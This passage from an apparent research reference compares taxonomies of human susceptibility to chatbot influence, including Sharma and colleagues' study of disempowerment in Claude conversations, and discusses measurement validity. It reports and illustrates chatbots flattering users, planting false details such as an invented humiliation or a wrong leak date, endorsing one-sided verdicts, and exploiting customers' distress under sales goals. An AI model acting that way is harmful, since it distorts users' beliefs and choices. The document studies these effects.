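| H22 | Authority internalisation bias | Coming to treat the system's view as one's own |
| H23 | Reflection delegation susceptibility | Letting the system do one's self-examination |
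| H24 | Criteria collapse | Judging answers by their structure and confidence |
| H26 | Oversight vigilance decrement | Missing problems after too many alerts |
| H34 | Adaptive persuasion loop susceptibility | Becoming easier to steer as person and system adapt to each other |

The taxonomy also covers people who trust AI too little. Benson lists "trust oscillation" and "A-Noosemic Withdrawal" among the states that can follow a system's mistake. Including them is a strength, because someone who abandons a good adviser after one error has also misjudged how much to trust it.

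Another good idea is to pair the person's state with the machine's behaviour. In Neural Horizons' *Cognitive Conversational Revolution 3*, a student working on an essay shortly before midnight accepts a chatbot's account of what she "really means". Neither her tiredness nor the chatbot's fluency explains this alone. The pairing makes sense because, even when tired, she might be no more open than usual to flattery about her appearance.

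Neural Horizons' *The Context Layer* adds "overlays" such as grief and youth, which call for stricter safeguards. This category groups a passing condition with a stage of life. The difference may not matter for deciding when to be careful, but a company would need to check for grief much more often than for age.

Nobody appears to have tested the taxonomy itself. Benson's essays rely on other people's experiments. Neural Horizons' *Cognitive Environmental Capture* rates this evidence as strongest for persuasion, trust, false memories and some forms of emotional dependence, mixed for companionship, and thin for the idea that people gradually adopt an AI's description of who they are.

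Good evidence for an effect does not by itself support the category used to explain it. Cheng and colleagues' participants felt more in the right after supportive replies. Benson links this to authority internalisation (H22) and reflection delegation (H23), but the experiments measured neither. Participants may have taken the support as one more opinion in their favour.

The same problem affects the entry for anthropomorphism. Neural Horizons' *Cognitive Susceptibility 1* describes an experiment in which all 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated emergency, although half had seen it malfunction minutes earlier. Benson suggests they may have treated it as a humanlike authority figure. They may also have assumed that a building's emergency robot knows where the exits are, which would be automation over-reliance, or followed it because it was moving and they had no better plan.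 To choose between these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary how human the robot looked and see whether fewer people followed a less humanlike one.

Several entries are hard to tell apart. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive a friend, and accepts the answer, could be showing H2, H4, H22 or H23. Benson wants readers to treat the entries as interacting states, not as separate syndromes, so some overlap is deliberate, but the overlap makes the taxonomy hard to prove wrong. If the numbering has no gaps, there are 34 entries, and any of the 561 possible pairs could turn out to describe the same thing.

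### Signs in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, studied how often a chatbot might "disempower" its users. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Under their definition, a conversation could disempower someone by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their own value judgements, or leading them to act against their values.

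Suppose a town wants to clear a forest for a development. A chatbot could persuade a resident that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife against her own values, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position. In the last case, she could understand both the facts and her own values and still send the comment.

Transcripts seldom reveal what people truly value, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. It also graded four "amplifying factors", which the researchers expected to make disempowerment more likely. They chose factors that stood out in early analyses and could be identified from a single conversation, and they don't claim the list is complete.

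Each factor has four grades, from none to severe. The table shows the top two and the number of conversations the researchers analysed at those grades.

| Factor | Moderate | Severe | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority projection | Regularly puts the AI's judgement above their own | Submits to the AI completely, as to a ruler or god | 539 |
| Attachment | Strong bond that substitutes for a relationship | Sense of self bound up with the AI | 4,150 |
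| Reliance and dependency | Has difficulty functioning without the AI | Cannot function without it | 3,850 |
| Vulnerability | Acute distress, major upheaval or impaired judgement | Acute crisis or imminent danger | 31,222 |

Dividing the counts by 1.5 million conversations gives rough rates of one in 2,800 for authority projection, one in 360 for attachment, one in 390 for reliance and dependency, and one in 50 for vulnerability. The counts come from the stage at which the researchers grouped similar conversations, so the full totals may differ somewhat. Severe vulnerability alone appeared in about one conversation in 300.

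These rates are per conversation, not per person, so a hundred conversations about a breakup could come from a hundred users or from one. Because the researchers looked at each conversation separately, they could find someone who says they can't get through the day without Claude, but would miss someone who opens it forty times a day and never mentions it.

"Reliance and dependency" here means needing the chatbot to cope, not acting on what it says. "Vulnerability" means distressing circumstances such as a mental health crisis, a major life change or isolation. Such circumstances don't necessarily make someone easier to influence, and one aim of the study was to find out whether they do.

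#### How a language model graded the conversations

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as routine technical work. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then graded the rest. In a comparison with human raters, Haiku kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and more than 95% of Opus's grades were within one level of the human grade.

The second figure, agreement within one level, is weak evidence that the model can tell mild attachment from moderate. On a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe". The distinction matters because the table counts attachment only from moderate upward.

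The classifier for authority projection picked up some conversations that didn't fit the category. When Sharma and colleagues sorted those 539 conversations by the AI's role, the most common role was an expert or mentor. In the second most common group, users made the AI call them "Master", which is the reverse of authority projection. The researchers acknowledge this as a flaw in the classifier. Other users called the AI "Master" during role play, but they may not defer to it on real decisions, such as what to do with their savings.

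#### Whether the factors go with harm

The researchers found that as a factor became more severe, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment mostly rose. The pattern was clearest for vulnerability and for reliance and dependency.

They also looked for signs that the potential had become real. Some users acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, by cancelling subscriptions or ending relationships. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs of a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations (about 720), and signs of a distorted action in 0.018% (about 270). The researchers found no sign of a distorted value judgement, but people who have absorbed someone else's values may never notice that they have.

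Among conversations that already had the potential, these signs became more common as each of the four factors became more severe. The associations were strongest for authority projection and attachment. This is the best evidence for the categories in any published scheme, because it comes from real users and links each category to an outcome.

This association doesn't show that the factors amplify harm, though. The same model graded both the factor and the harm from the same transcript, and their definitions overlap. "You know better than me" is an example of authority projection, which is a factor, while "I only trust your ethical guidance" is an example of distorted value judgement, which is a harm. A user who says one will often say the other, so the overlapping definitions produce part of the association. Conversation length could also contribute, since a conversation with 200 exchanges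 has more room than a short one for signs of both attachment and regret.

To test for amplification, researchers would have to give the same reply to users with and without the factor, which an observational study can't do. Claude may well write differently to someone in crisis, and that alone could produce different outcomes.

Trends over time are even harder to interpret. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, signs of vulnerability rose substantially between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot tell whether users were in more distress, users were more willing to talk about it, or different people were leaving ratings.

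The study covers only one company's chatbot, and most of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the researchers published the instructions they gave the grading model, so other companies could apply the same scheme to their own conversations and compare the results.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it classifies | Categories that concern people | How its creators made it | Evidence for the categories |
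|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Sayed and colleagues' map | Mechanisms of persuasion and their context | Audience's predispositions, as one condition among several | Review of earlier research | None of its own |
| Cognitive Attack Taxonomy | Attacks and the features of the mind they use | Many of its 350 or more entries | Collected from psychology and security practice | A grade for each entry, mixing frequency with effectiveness |
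| CCS-7 | Weaknesses in reasoning | Seven, shared with AI models | Adapted from research on human thinking | A training trial with 151 people, which tested a lesson |
| Cognitive Susceptibility Taxonomy | States of a person using AI | More than thirty | One author's synthesis | Other people's experiments on related effects |
| Sharma and colleagues' amplifying factors | Signs in a conversation | Four, each with four grades | Chosen from early analyses of real conversations | Association with signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations |

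The longer lists have less evidence behind each category. One author cannot check thirty-four categories against human raters the way a team can check four. But the short list is short partly because it omits susceptibilities that don't show in a transcript. It leaves out suggestibility, for example, because a user who silently accepts a false detail gives no sign of it.

### One quarrel in five schemes

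Leo moved to a new city in the spring and has made no friends there. He and his sister have quarrelled about who should look after their father. He gives a chatbot his side of the story and asks who is right. It replies that his sister is manipulative and that he owes her nothing. Leo types "you know better than me", asks what he should say to her, and sends her the chatbot's suggested message word for word.

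In El-Sayed and colleagues' map, Leo's loneliness is a predisposition and the chatbot's sympathy is a way of building rapport. The map explains why the combination is worrying but has no more specific category for Leo.

The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy would list a user's deference to authority as a vulnerability, but it is less clear what the attack would be. The wiki's introduction describes exploits as the work of a "threat actor", meaning anyone who isn't completely open about their intentions, and a chatbot may have no intentions to hide. The draft second version fits this case better because it allows for an assistant exploiting someone's trust without malice, if its behaviour doesn't match that person's goals.

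Leo's case would probably fall under false authority in the CCS-7. The CCS-7's categories concern errors in reasoning, so none obviously covers the loneliness that made him ask a chatbot.

Benson's taxonomy has too many places where Leo's case could fit. Neural Horizons finds eight states in a very similar quarrel: H2, H3, H4, H8, H20, H22, H23 and H34. Leo's loneliness could add H6 and H14. This could help a designer, since each entry suggests a different remedy. Prompting Leo to describe his sister's best argument would work against H3, while asking him to draft his own message first would work against H23. But a researcher counting cases like Leo's would not know whether to count one case or ten.

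Sharma and colleagues give "you know better than me" as an example of moderate authority projection, although a single remark might be rated only "mild". The verdict on Leo's sister creates potential for a distorted value judgement, and the borrowed message for a distorted action. Leo's isolation would count as vulnerability under the scheme only if he mentioned it. If he described only the quarrel, he could look like someone with many people to turn to. He has shown no attachment or dependence, and the scheme rightly separates these from his deference, whereas Benson's longer chain of states tends to merge them.

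Authority seems to be the most widely shared category, appearing in four of the five schemes, but each scheme uses it for something different. In the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, it is a tendency that almost everyone has. In Benson's scheme, it is a misjudgement a person makes in the moment. In the CCS-7, it is a type of reasoning error, and in Sharma and colleagues' scheme, it is something the user typed. Counts made under one scheme therefore can't be substituted for counts made under another.

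Benson and Sharma and colleagues differ even more in how they treat agreement. Leo wanted to hear that he was right, and this may have mattered more than any belief in the chatbot's wisdom. Benson covers this desire under confirmation-loop bias. Sharma and colleagues record sycophancy as the chatbot's behavior and have no factor for how strongly a user responds to it, so two users who received the same flattering verdict would get the same grade even if one dismissed it.

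None of the schemes accounts for what Leo would have done without the chatbot. If he had already decided not to apologise and wanted help only with the wording, the conversation may have changed very little, but he could still have typed every word that the schemes use to classify him.

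## How to define, separate and order the categories

Four of the published schemes have a category for authority, but a user who belongs in it under one scheme may not under another. A good category is specific enough that two researchers who read about the same user would usually agree on whether it applies. That takes six pieces of information, shown here for suggestibility:

- a definition: readiness to accept what someone implies or presupposes, without assessing it
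- a trigger: a false detail in a sentence about something else
- what it changes: a memory or belief
- its nearest neighbour, and a case that separates the two: compliance, as when the man with the old boiler types "fine, because of the crack" but knows there is no crack
- a measure: how many false details people accept, compared with people who never heard them
- a grade for the evidence: moderate, because it comes from two fairly small experiments

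Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that defining something implies that it differs from other things. Anyone who proposes a category therefore has to show that it differs from neighbouring categories, which are easy to leave out of a definition.

### Jingle and jangle

A jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name. A jangle fallacy is assuming that they capture different things because their names differ. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) gives an example of each. Two personality scales share the name "orderliness", but one includes "I can never find anything" and the other "I do unexpected things", so a tidy but spontaneous person could score high on the first and low on the second. Grit and conscientiousness sound like different traits,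 but "I finish whatever I begin" could measure either.

The published schemes use "authority" to mean different things, and "dependence" may be an even less consistent label. The review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* compares what researchers said they were studying with what their questions covered. Of the seven studies it lists on over-reliance on AI for thinking, only two mainly asked about that, while three asked about addiction or compulsive use and two used a mixture. Another study in the review, of a companion app, borrowed seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction.

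The questionnaire in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* combines excessive trust, compulsive use and difficulty coping without a chatbot into one score. A student who rarely uses a chatbot but believes everything it says could therefore get the same score as a compulsive user who doubts its answers. The first student needs to learn to check answers, and the second needs help to cut down. The scale in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* partly avoids this problem by scoring emotional dependence, functional dependence, cognitive dependence and loss of control separately.

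This research has jangles too. One scale in the review has a part for "functional dependence" that mostly measures trust in what the model writes. According to *Beyond redundancy*, psychologists pay more attention to jangles than to jingles because jangles are fairly easy to detect with standard statistical tools.

Putting more personality scales under one name removes jangles but can create jingles, and splitting names does the reverse. In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) used a language model to compare the wording of 459 scales with the wording of their names. They found 340 possible jingles and 164 possible jangles, though the totals depend on how similar two scales must be to count as the same. Their best compromise used 68 names, about a quarter of the original number, and reduced the total from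 504 possible errors to 228, nearly all of them jingles.

Anyone classifying susceptibilities faces the same choice. A single category of "dependence" would hide the difference between the two students, while thirty-four categories would probably include several names for the same thing.

### Testing whether two scales measure two things

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, preferably ones that use a different method. Two measures of different things have discriminant validity if they don't agree too closely.

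Suppose researchers write one scale for trust in chatbots and another for attachment to them, and the scores correlate at 0.65. This looks low enough for the scales to be measuring two things. But both scores contain random error, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. If the scales have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the correction is

corrected correlation = 0.65 / √(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.65 / √0.56 ≈ 0.87

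Without random error, people's scores on the two scales would line up closely, so the scales may be measuring one thing.

Rönkkö and Cho (2022) found in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* that researchers generally see a problem when the corrected correlation is above 0.9 and none when it is below 0.8. Researchers disagree about values in between. One team accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at 0.83, while another criticised grit and conscientiousness as redundant at 0.84.

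Rönkkö and Cho consider it probably safe to treat two scales as distinct if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for their correlation is between 0.8 and 0.9. With 200 respondents, the interval in the example would run from about 0.75 to 0.97, even if the reliabilities were known exactly. Because the upper end is 0.97, they would want evidence from earlier studies before treating trust and attachment as separate.

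The correction makes a difference to De Duro and colleagues' trust index. They report a correlation of 0.55 between its two parts, closeness and reliance, but this is a Kendall's tau, which is usually lower than an ordinary correlation. If the scores follow bell curves, it corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.76, and correcting for the reliability of the two parts raises that to about 0.91. This is close to the 0.94 from their factor analysis, so the reported 0.55 is not good evidence that closeness and reliance are distinct.

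A correlation cutoff can't by itself settle whether two categories are distinct, though. Rönkkö and Cho imagine two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below. Their readings would correlate at only about 0.45, although both measure temperature. A high correlation can also come from the choice of participants. If people who distrust a companion app soon delete it, a survey of long-term users will include few who are attached to the app without trusting it, or the reverse.

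*What are we really measuring?* argues that similar wording can also mislead by making questions appear to belong together. One scale, used in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), includes the statements that an AI "likely cares about our well-being" and that it "is likely sincerely concerned about addressing the problems of human users". Answers to the two were more closely related than the trait they were meant to measure could explain.

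Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, also recommends comparing how the two scales relate to other variables. If trust predicted who follows a chatbot's advice and attachment predicted who grieves when the service closes, both scales would be worth keeping even at 0.87.

### Using more than one method

Scores from two questionnaires may correlate only because both are questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods. They give an example from 1934 in which psychologists measured schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty through classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy scores on the word-association test. Perhaps children gave high ratings for everything to classmates they liked.

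The word test was very unreliable (0.28), which helps explain the low figure. But even after correction for unreliability, the two measures of courtesy correlate at only about 0.27, while classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate at about 0.91.

Researchers could do the same for trust and suggestibility with chatbots by giving people a questionnaire on each, then counting how often each person adopts a chatbot's unexplained answers (trust) and its false details (suggestibility). The table uses invented correlations to show two patterns they might find.

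| Measures compared | Two real categories | Questionnaires mostly detect a habit of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: questionnaire and conversation | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Suggestibility: questionnaire and conversation | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Trust and suggestibility: both questionnaires | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Trust and suggestibility: both conversations | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the first pattern, measures of the same trait taken by different methods correlate more strongly than measures of different traits. In the second, the two questionnaires correlate with each other but predict little of what people do. A researcher who used only questionnaires would see just the 0.60 correlation and might conclude that trusting people are suggestible.

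Grading chat transcripts is another possible method, but it would need the same tests. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) examined 17 influential papers that measured social concepts from text and found comparatively little of the evidence that best shows what a measure captures.

Experiments can also separate categories by changing one response without changing another. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback about an advisor's errors reduced people's reliance on the advisor. If the same feedback had no effect on false memories, and a warning about leading questions reduced false memories but not reliance, it would be hard to argue that trust and suggestibility were the same.

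### Ways of ordering the categories

Categories can be ordered by how long a susceptibility lasts and what it is tied to. Some susceptibilities are traits, some are passing states such as exhaustion, and some exist only in a person's relationship with one chatbot. This order helps in deciding when to measure them. A company could ask about a trait once, but it would have to detect exhaustion while the person is exhausted.

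The categories can also be ordered by stage of processing, from noticing a message to understanding it, accepting it, remembering it and acting on it. This order helps with choosing a remedy. For example, a delay before a purchase can stop someone from acting on a claim they have already accepted. But the stages are hard to observe, because a transcript seldom shows whether a user rejected a claim or never read it.

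Experimenters may prefer to order categories by what changes: belief, memory, confidence, reliance or action. They can measure each of these with and without the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues use a similar order for beliefs, value judgements and actions. The weakness of ordering by outcome is that one outcome can have several causes. A man might cancel his insurance because of a good argument, a false memory of a price rise or a wish to please the chatbot, and each cause would call for a different response.

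Ordering the categories by the system's behaviour suits designers and regulators best, because they can change a system more easily than they can change its users. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* has six groups: trust and rapport, humanlike features, personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies, and changes to how choices are presented. This order does little to explain why two people react differently to the same behaviour.

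In a tree like the one biologists use for animals, one of these orders has to come first, and each case must go on a single branch. This is awkward because the same behaviour can fit on several branches. El-Sayed and colleagues put sycophancy under trust and rapport and "adaptation to views" under personalisation, but a chatbot that echoes a user's opinion does both. They acknowledge that features overlap and can contribute to more than one mechanism.

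*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* ran into a similar problem. It first divided AI use into use for practical tasks, use for emotional support, and use that is out of control. But either of the first two can also get out of control. The review therefore switched to two separate questions, what people want from the AI and how well they control their use. Nobody has tested this arrangement, but it removes the overlap.

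Separate dimensions also need fewer labels than a tree. A tree with three durations, five outcomes and six kinds of system behaviour has 3 × 5 × 6 = 90 branches, so 1,000 cases would average about 11 per branch. Separate dimensions need only 3 + 5 + 6 = 14 labels, and researchers can use all 1,000 cases to study each dimension. They would still have to look for combinations that matter. For instance, if grief made people more responsive to flattery but not to arguments, averaging over both would hide the difference.

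### A provisional table

The two tables below apply these requirements to the five susceptibilities. They are this reference's own synthesis, and nobody has tested them as a whole. The first table covers definitions, triggers and effects.

| Susceptibility | Definition | Typical trigger | What mainly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadability | Readiness to change one's mind in response to arguments and appeals | A case for or against something | Belief or choice |
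| Suggestibility | Readiness to accept what someone implies, without assessing it | A false detail that the chatbot takes for granted | Memory or belief |
| Response to a trusted source | Readiness to accept something because of where it comes from | A confident answer that the person can't check | Reliance or action |
| Response to a relationship | Readiness to go along with a system because one treats it as a person or feels close to it | Claims of feelings, shared history, reproaches | Feelings, time spent or action |
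| Response to agreement and flattery | Readiness to become surer of oneself because the system agrees or gives praise | "You're right", with no new reason | Confidence |

The second gives each category's neighbour, a measure and two evidence grades, one for whether chatbots have the effect at all and one for whether some people are consistently more susceptible to it than others. "Strong" means that large randomised experiments agree, "moderate" that the experiments are few or small, "mixed" that experiments conflict, and "weak" that the evidence consists of small associations or people's own reports.

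| Susceptibility | Nearest neighbour, and a case that separates them | Measure | Effect | Lasting differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadability | Trusted source: someone ignores a bare answer but changes their mind on hearing the reasons | Change after sound and unsound arguments, compared with no argument | Strong | Weak |
| Suggestibility | Trusted source: someone would question a claim if the chatbot stated it openly, but absorbs it as an aside | False details accepted, compared with people who never heard them | Moderate | Untested with chatbots |
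| Trusted source | Persuadability: someone adopts an answer that comes with no reasons | Switches to right and wrong answers given without reasons, compared with no answer | Moderate | Weak |
| Relationship | Trusted source: someone does a favour for a chatbot they know is often wrong | Response to the same request from a familiar and an unfamiliar chatbot | Strong for closeness, mixed for influence | Weak |
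| Agreement and flattery | Persuadability: someone becomes surer without hearing a new reason | Change in confidence after agreement, compared with a neutral reply | Mixed | Barely studied |

Susceptibility is the difference an influence makes to a person, so none of these measures is a questionnaire. Questionnaires may still help predict it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item trust scale that predicted people's intention to rely on a system. Scores on the scale also changed when experimenters made the system more or less trustworthy.

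Any of the five can be a trait, a state or part of a relationship with one chatbot, so researchers should record that separately.

### Three hard cases

Nadia has talked to the same chatbot every evening for a year. When she says she might leave her job, it agrees that she deserves better and mentions "the way your manager humiliated you in March". There was a tense meeting in March, but nobody humiliated her. The chatbot then shows her that two rival firms pay more, and she resigns the next day.

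Four of the categories could apply to Nadia: relationship, agreement, suggestibility and persuadability. We can't tell from her story alone which of them mattered, and the pay comparison might have been enough by itself. To find out, experimenters would have to vary the four factors independently, which would take 2⁴ = 16 versions of the conversation and many participants with less at stake than she had. Until then, Nadia should count as one case with four possible triggers.

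Owen, an accountant, finds other people's mistakes for a living. At three in the morning, with water dripping through his ceiling, he asks a chatbot to help him fill in an insurance form. The chatbot writes that he reported an earlier leak within 24 hours. He had taken three days, but he copies the sentence onto the form.

If Owen now believes the sentence, he was in a suggestible state when he read it, though a test on an ordinary afternoon might have ranked him among the least suggestible users. He may instead have copied the sentence without taking it in, in which case he relied on the chatbot but his memory didn't change. Asking him a day later to recall when he reported the leak would help show which happened.

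Ingrid asks a chatbot for a hotel near the station. It lists three, and she books the first. She always picks the first option, so she would have booked whichever hotel came first. The chatbot offered no argument, false detail or compliment. She doesn't think it knows anything about hotels, and she feels no closeness to it.

The order of the list changed Ingrid's choice, but she fits none of the five categories. El-Sayed and colleagues' group for changes to how choices appear would cover what the chatbot did. Calling her susceptibility "trust" to fill the gap would create another jingle. It would be better to record her as unclassified, and to add a sixth category if experiments that shuffle such lists show that order affects many users' choices.

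### Objections to classifying users at all

A classification of human weaknesses could distract from who is at fault, and a company could use it to blame its customers. When an AI adviser with a hidden goal leads people to worse choices, as in Sabour and colleagues' trial, the fault lies with whoever gave the adviser that goal.

The best protection is to include the system's behaviour in every category, since that is what a company can change, though a company could still quote only the half of the table that describes users. The topic of a conversation also matters. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development, and many people presumably have both kinds. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with this potential,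 so a company that trains its model on users' approval may be encouraging the problem.

A list of weaknesses could help persuaders choose whom to target. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the concern that a model might identify highly neurotic people and send them frightening messages. But persuaders hardly need a published list to exploit weaknesses. The shopping and travel assistants in Jiang and colleagues' study exploited customers' distress when given only a sales goal. Scores attached to named people are more dangerous, because a persuader could use them to decide whom to approach and how. Researchers can publish categories and group averages without giving companies a reason to keep such scores.

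Labels can stigmatise people, as some past psychological diagnoses did. Wulff and Mata mention two that have been abandoned, hysteria, which was rooted in sexism, and "drapetomania", a supposed illness said to make enslaved people run away. A label such as "AI-dependent" could likewise make a lonely person's main source of comfort look like a symptom. *A critical narrative synthesis* therefore reserves "dependence" for people who have lost control of their use or come to harm, and calls other use "engagement". Sharma and colleagues also point out that deferring to someone is not in itself a problem, since children rightly defer to their parents.

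It would help to label responses instead of people. "Owen accepted a false detail when he was exhausted" is more accurate than "Owen is suggestible", and less insulting. This won't remove all stigma, because people may still shorten the first description to the second.

The common criticism that psychological scales rely on mostly Western samples is only partly true of research on chatbots. Of the 37 studies in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, 17 took place in China, four in Peru and three in the Philippines, but 20 studied college or university students. Many of the largest persuasion experiments, by contrast, used British or American adults.

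Differences between categories may therefore reflect differences between the populations studied. If dependence seemed to vary more than persuadability, this could be because students in China differ from adults in Britain. Researchers would have to measure both in the same people. They would also need to check that a question means the same thing in each country, because "a chatbot is like a friend to me" may be a strong claim in one language and a casual one in another. *A critical narrative synthesis* reports that such checks are still largely missing for scales of AI dependence.

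Finally, some categories will go out of date as models change, particularly those tied to one product, such as "problematic ChatGPT use". It helps to keep a susceptibility separate from how often a chatbot triggers it. For example, GPT-5 flattered people much less often than GPT-4.5 did in Jones and colleagues' experiments. People may respond to each compliment just as they did before, but they would receive far fewer.

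The evidence will go out of date sooner than the definitions, so each grade should include a date and name the models it is based on. Some categories may have to be dropped. Wulff and Mata note that chemists have discarded more proposed elements than the 118 now in the periodic table, while psychologists add concepts faster than they remove them. One database already lists more than 38,000 psychological tests.
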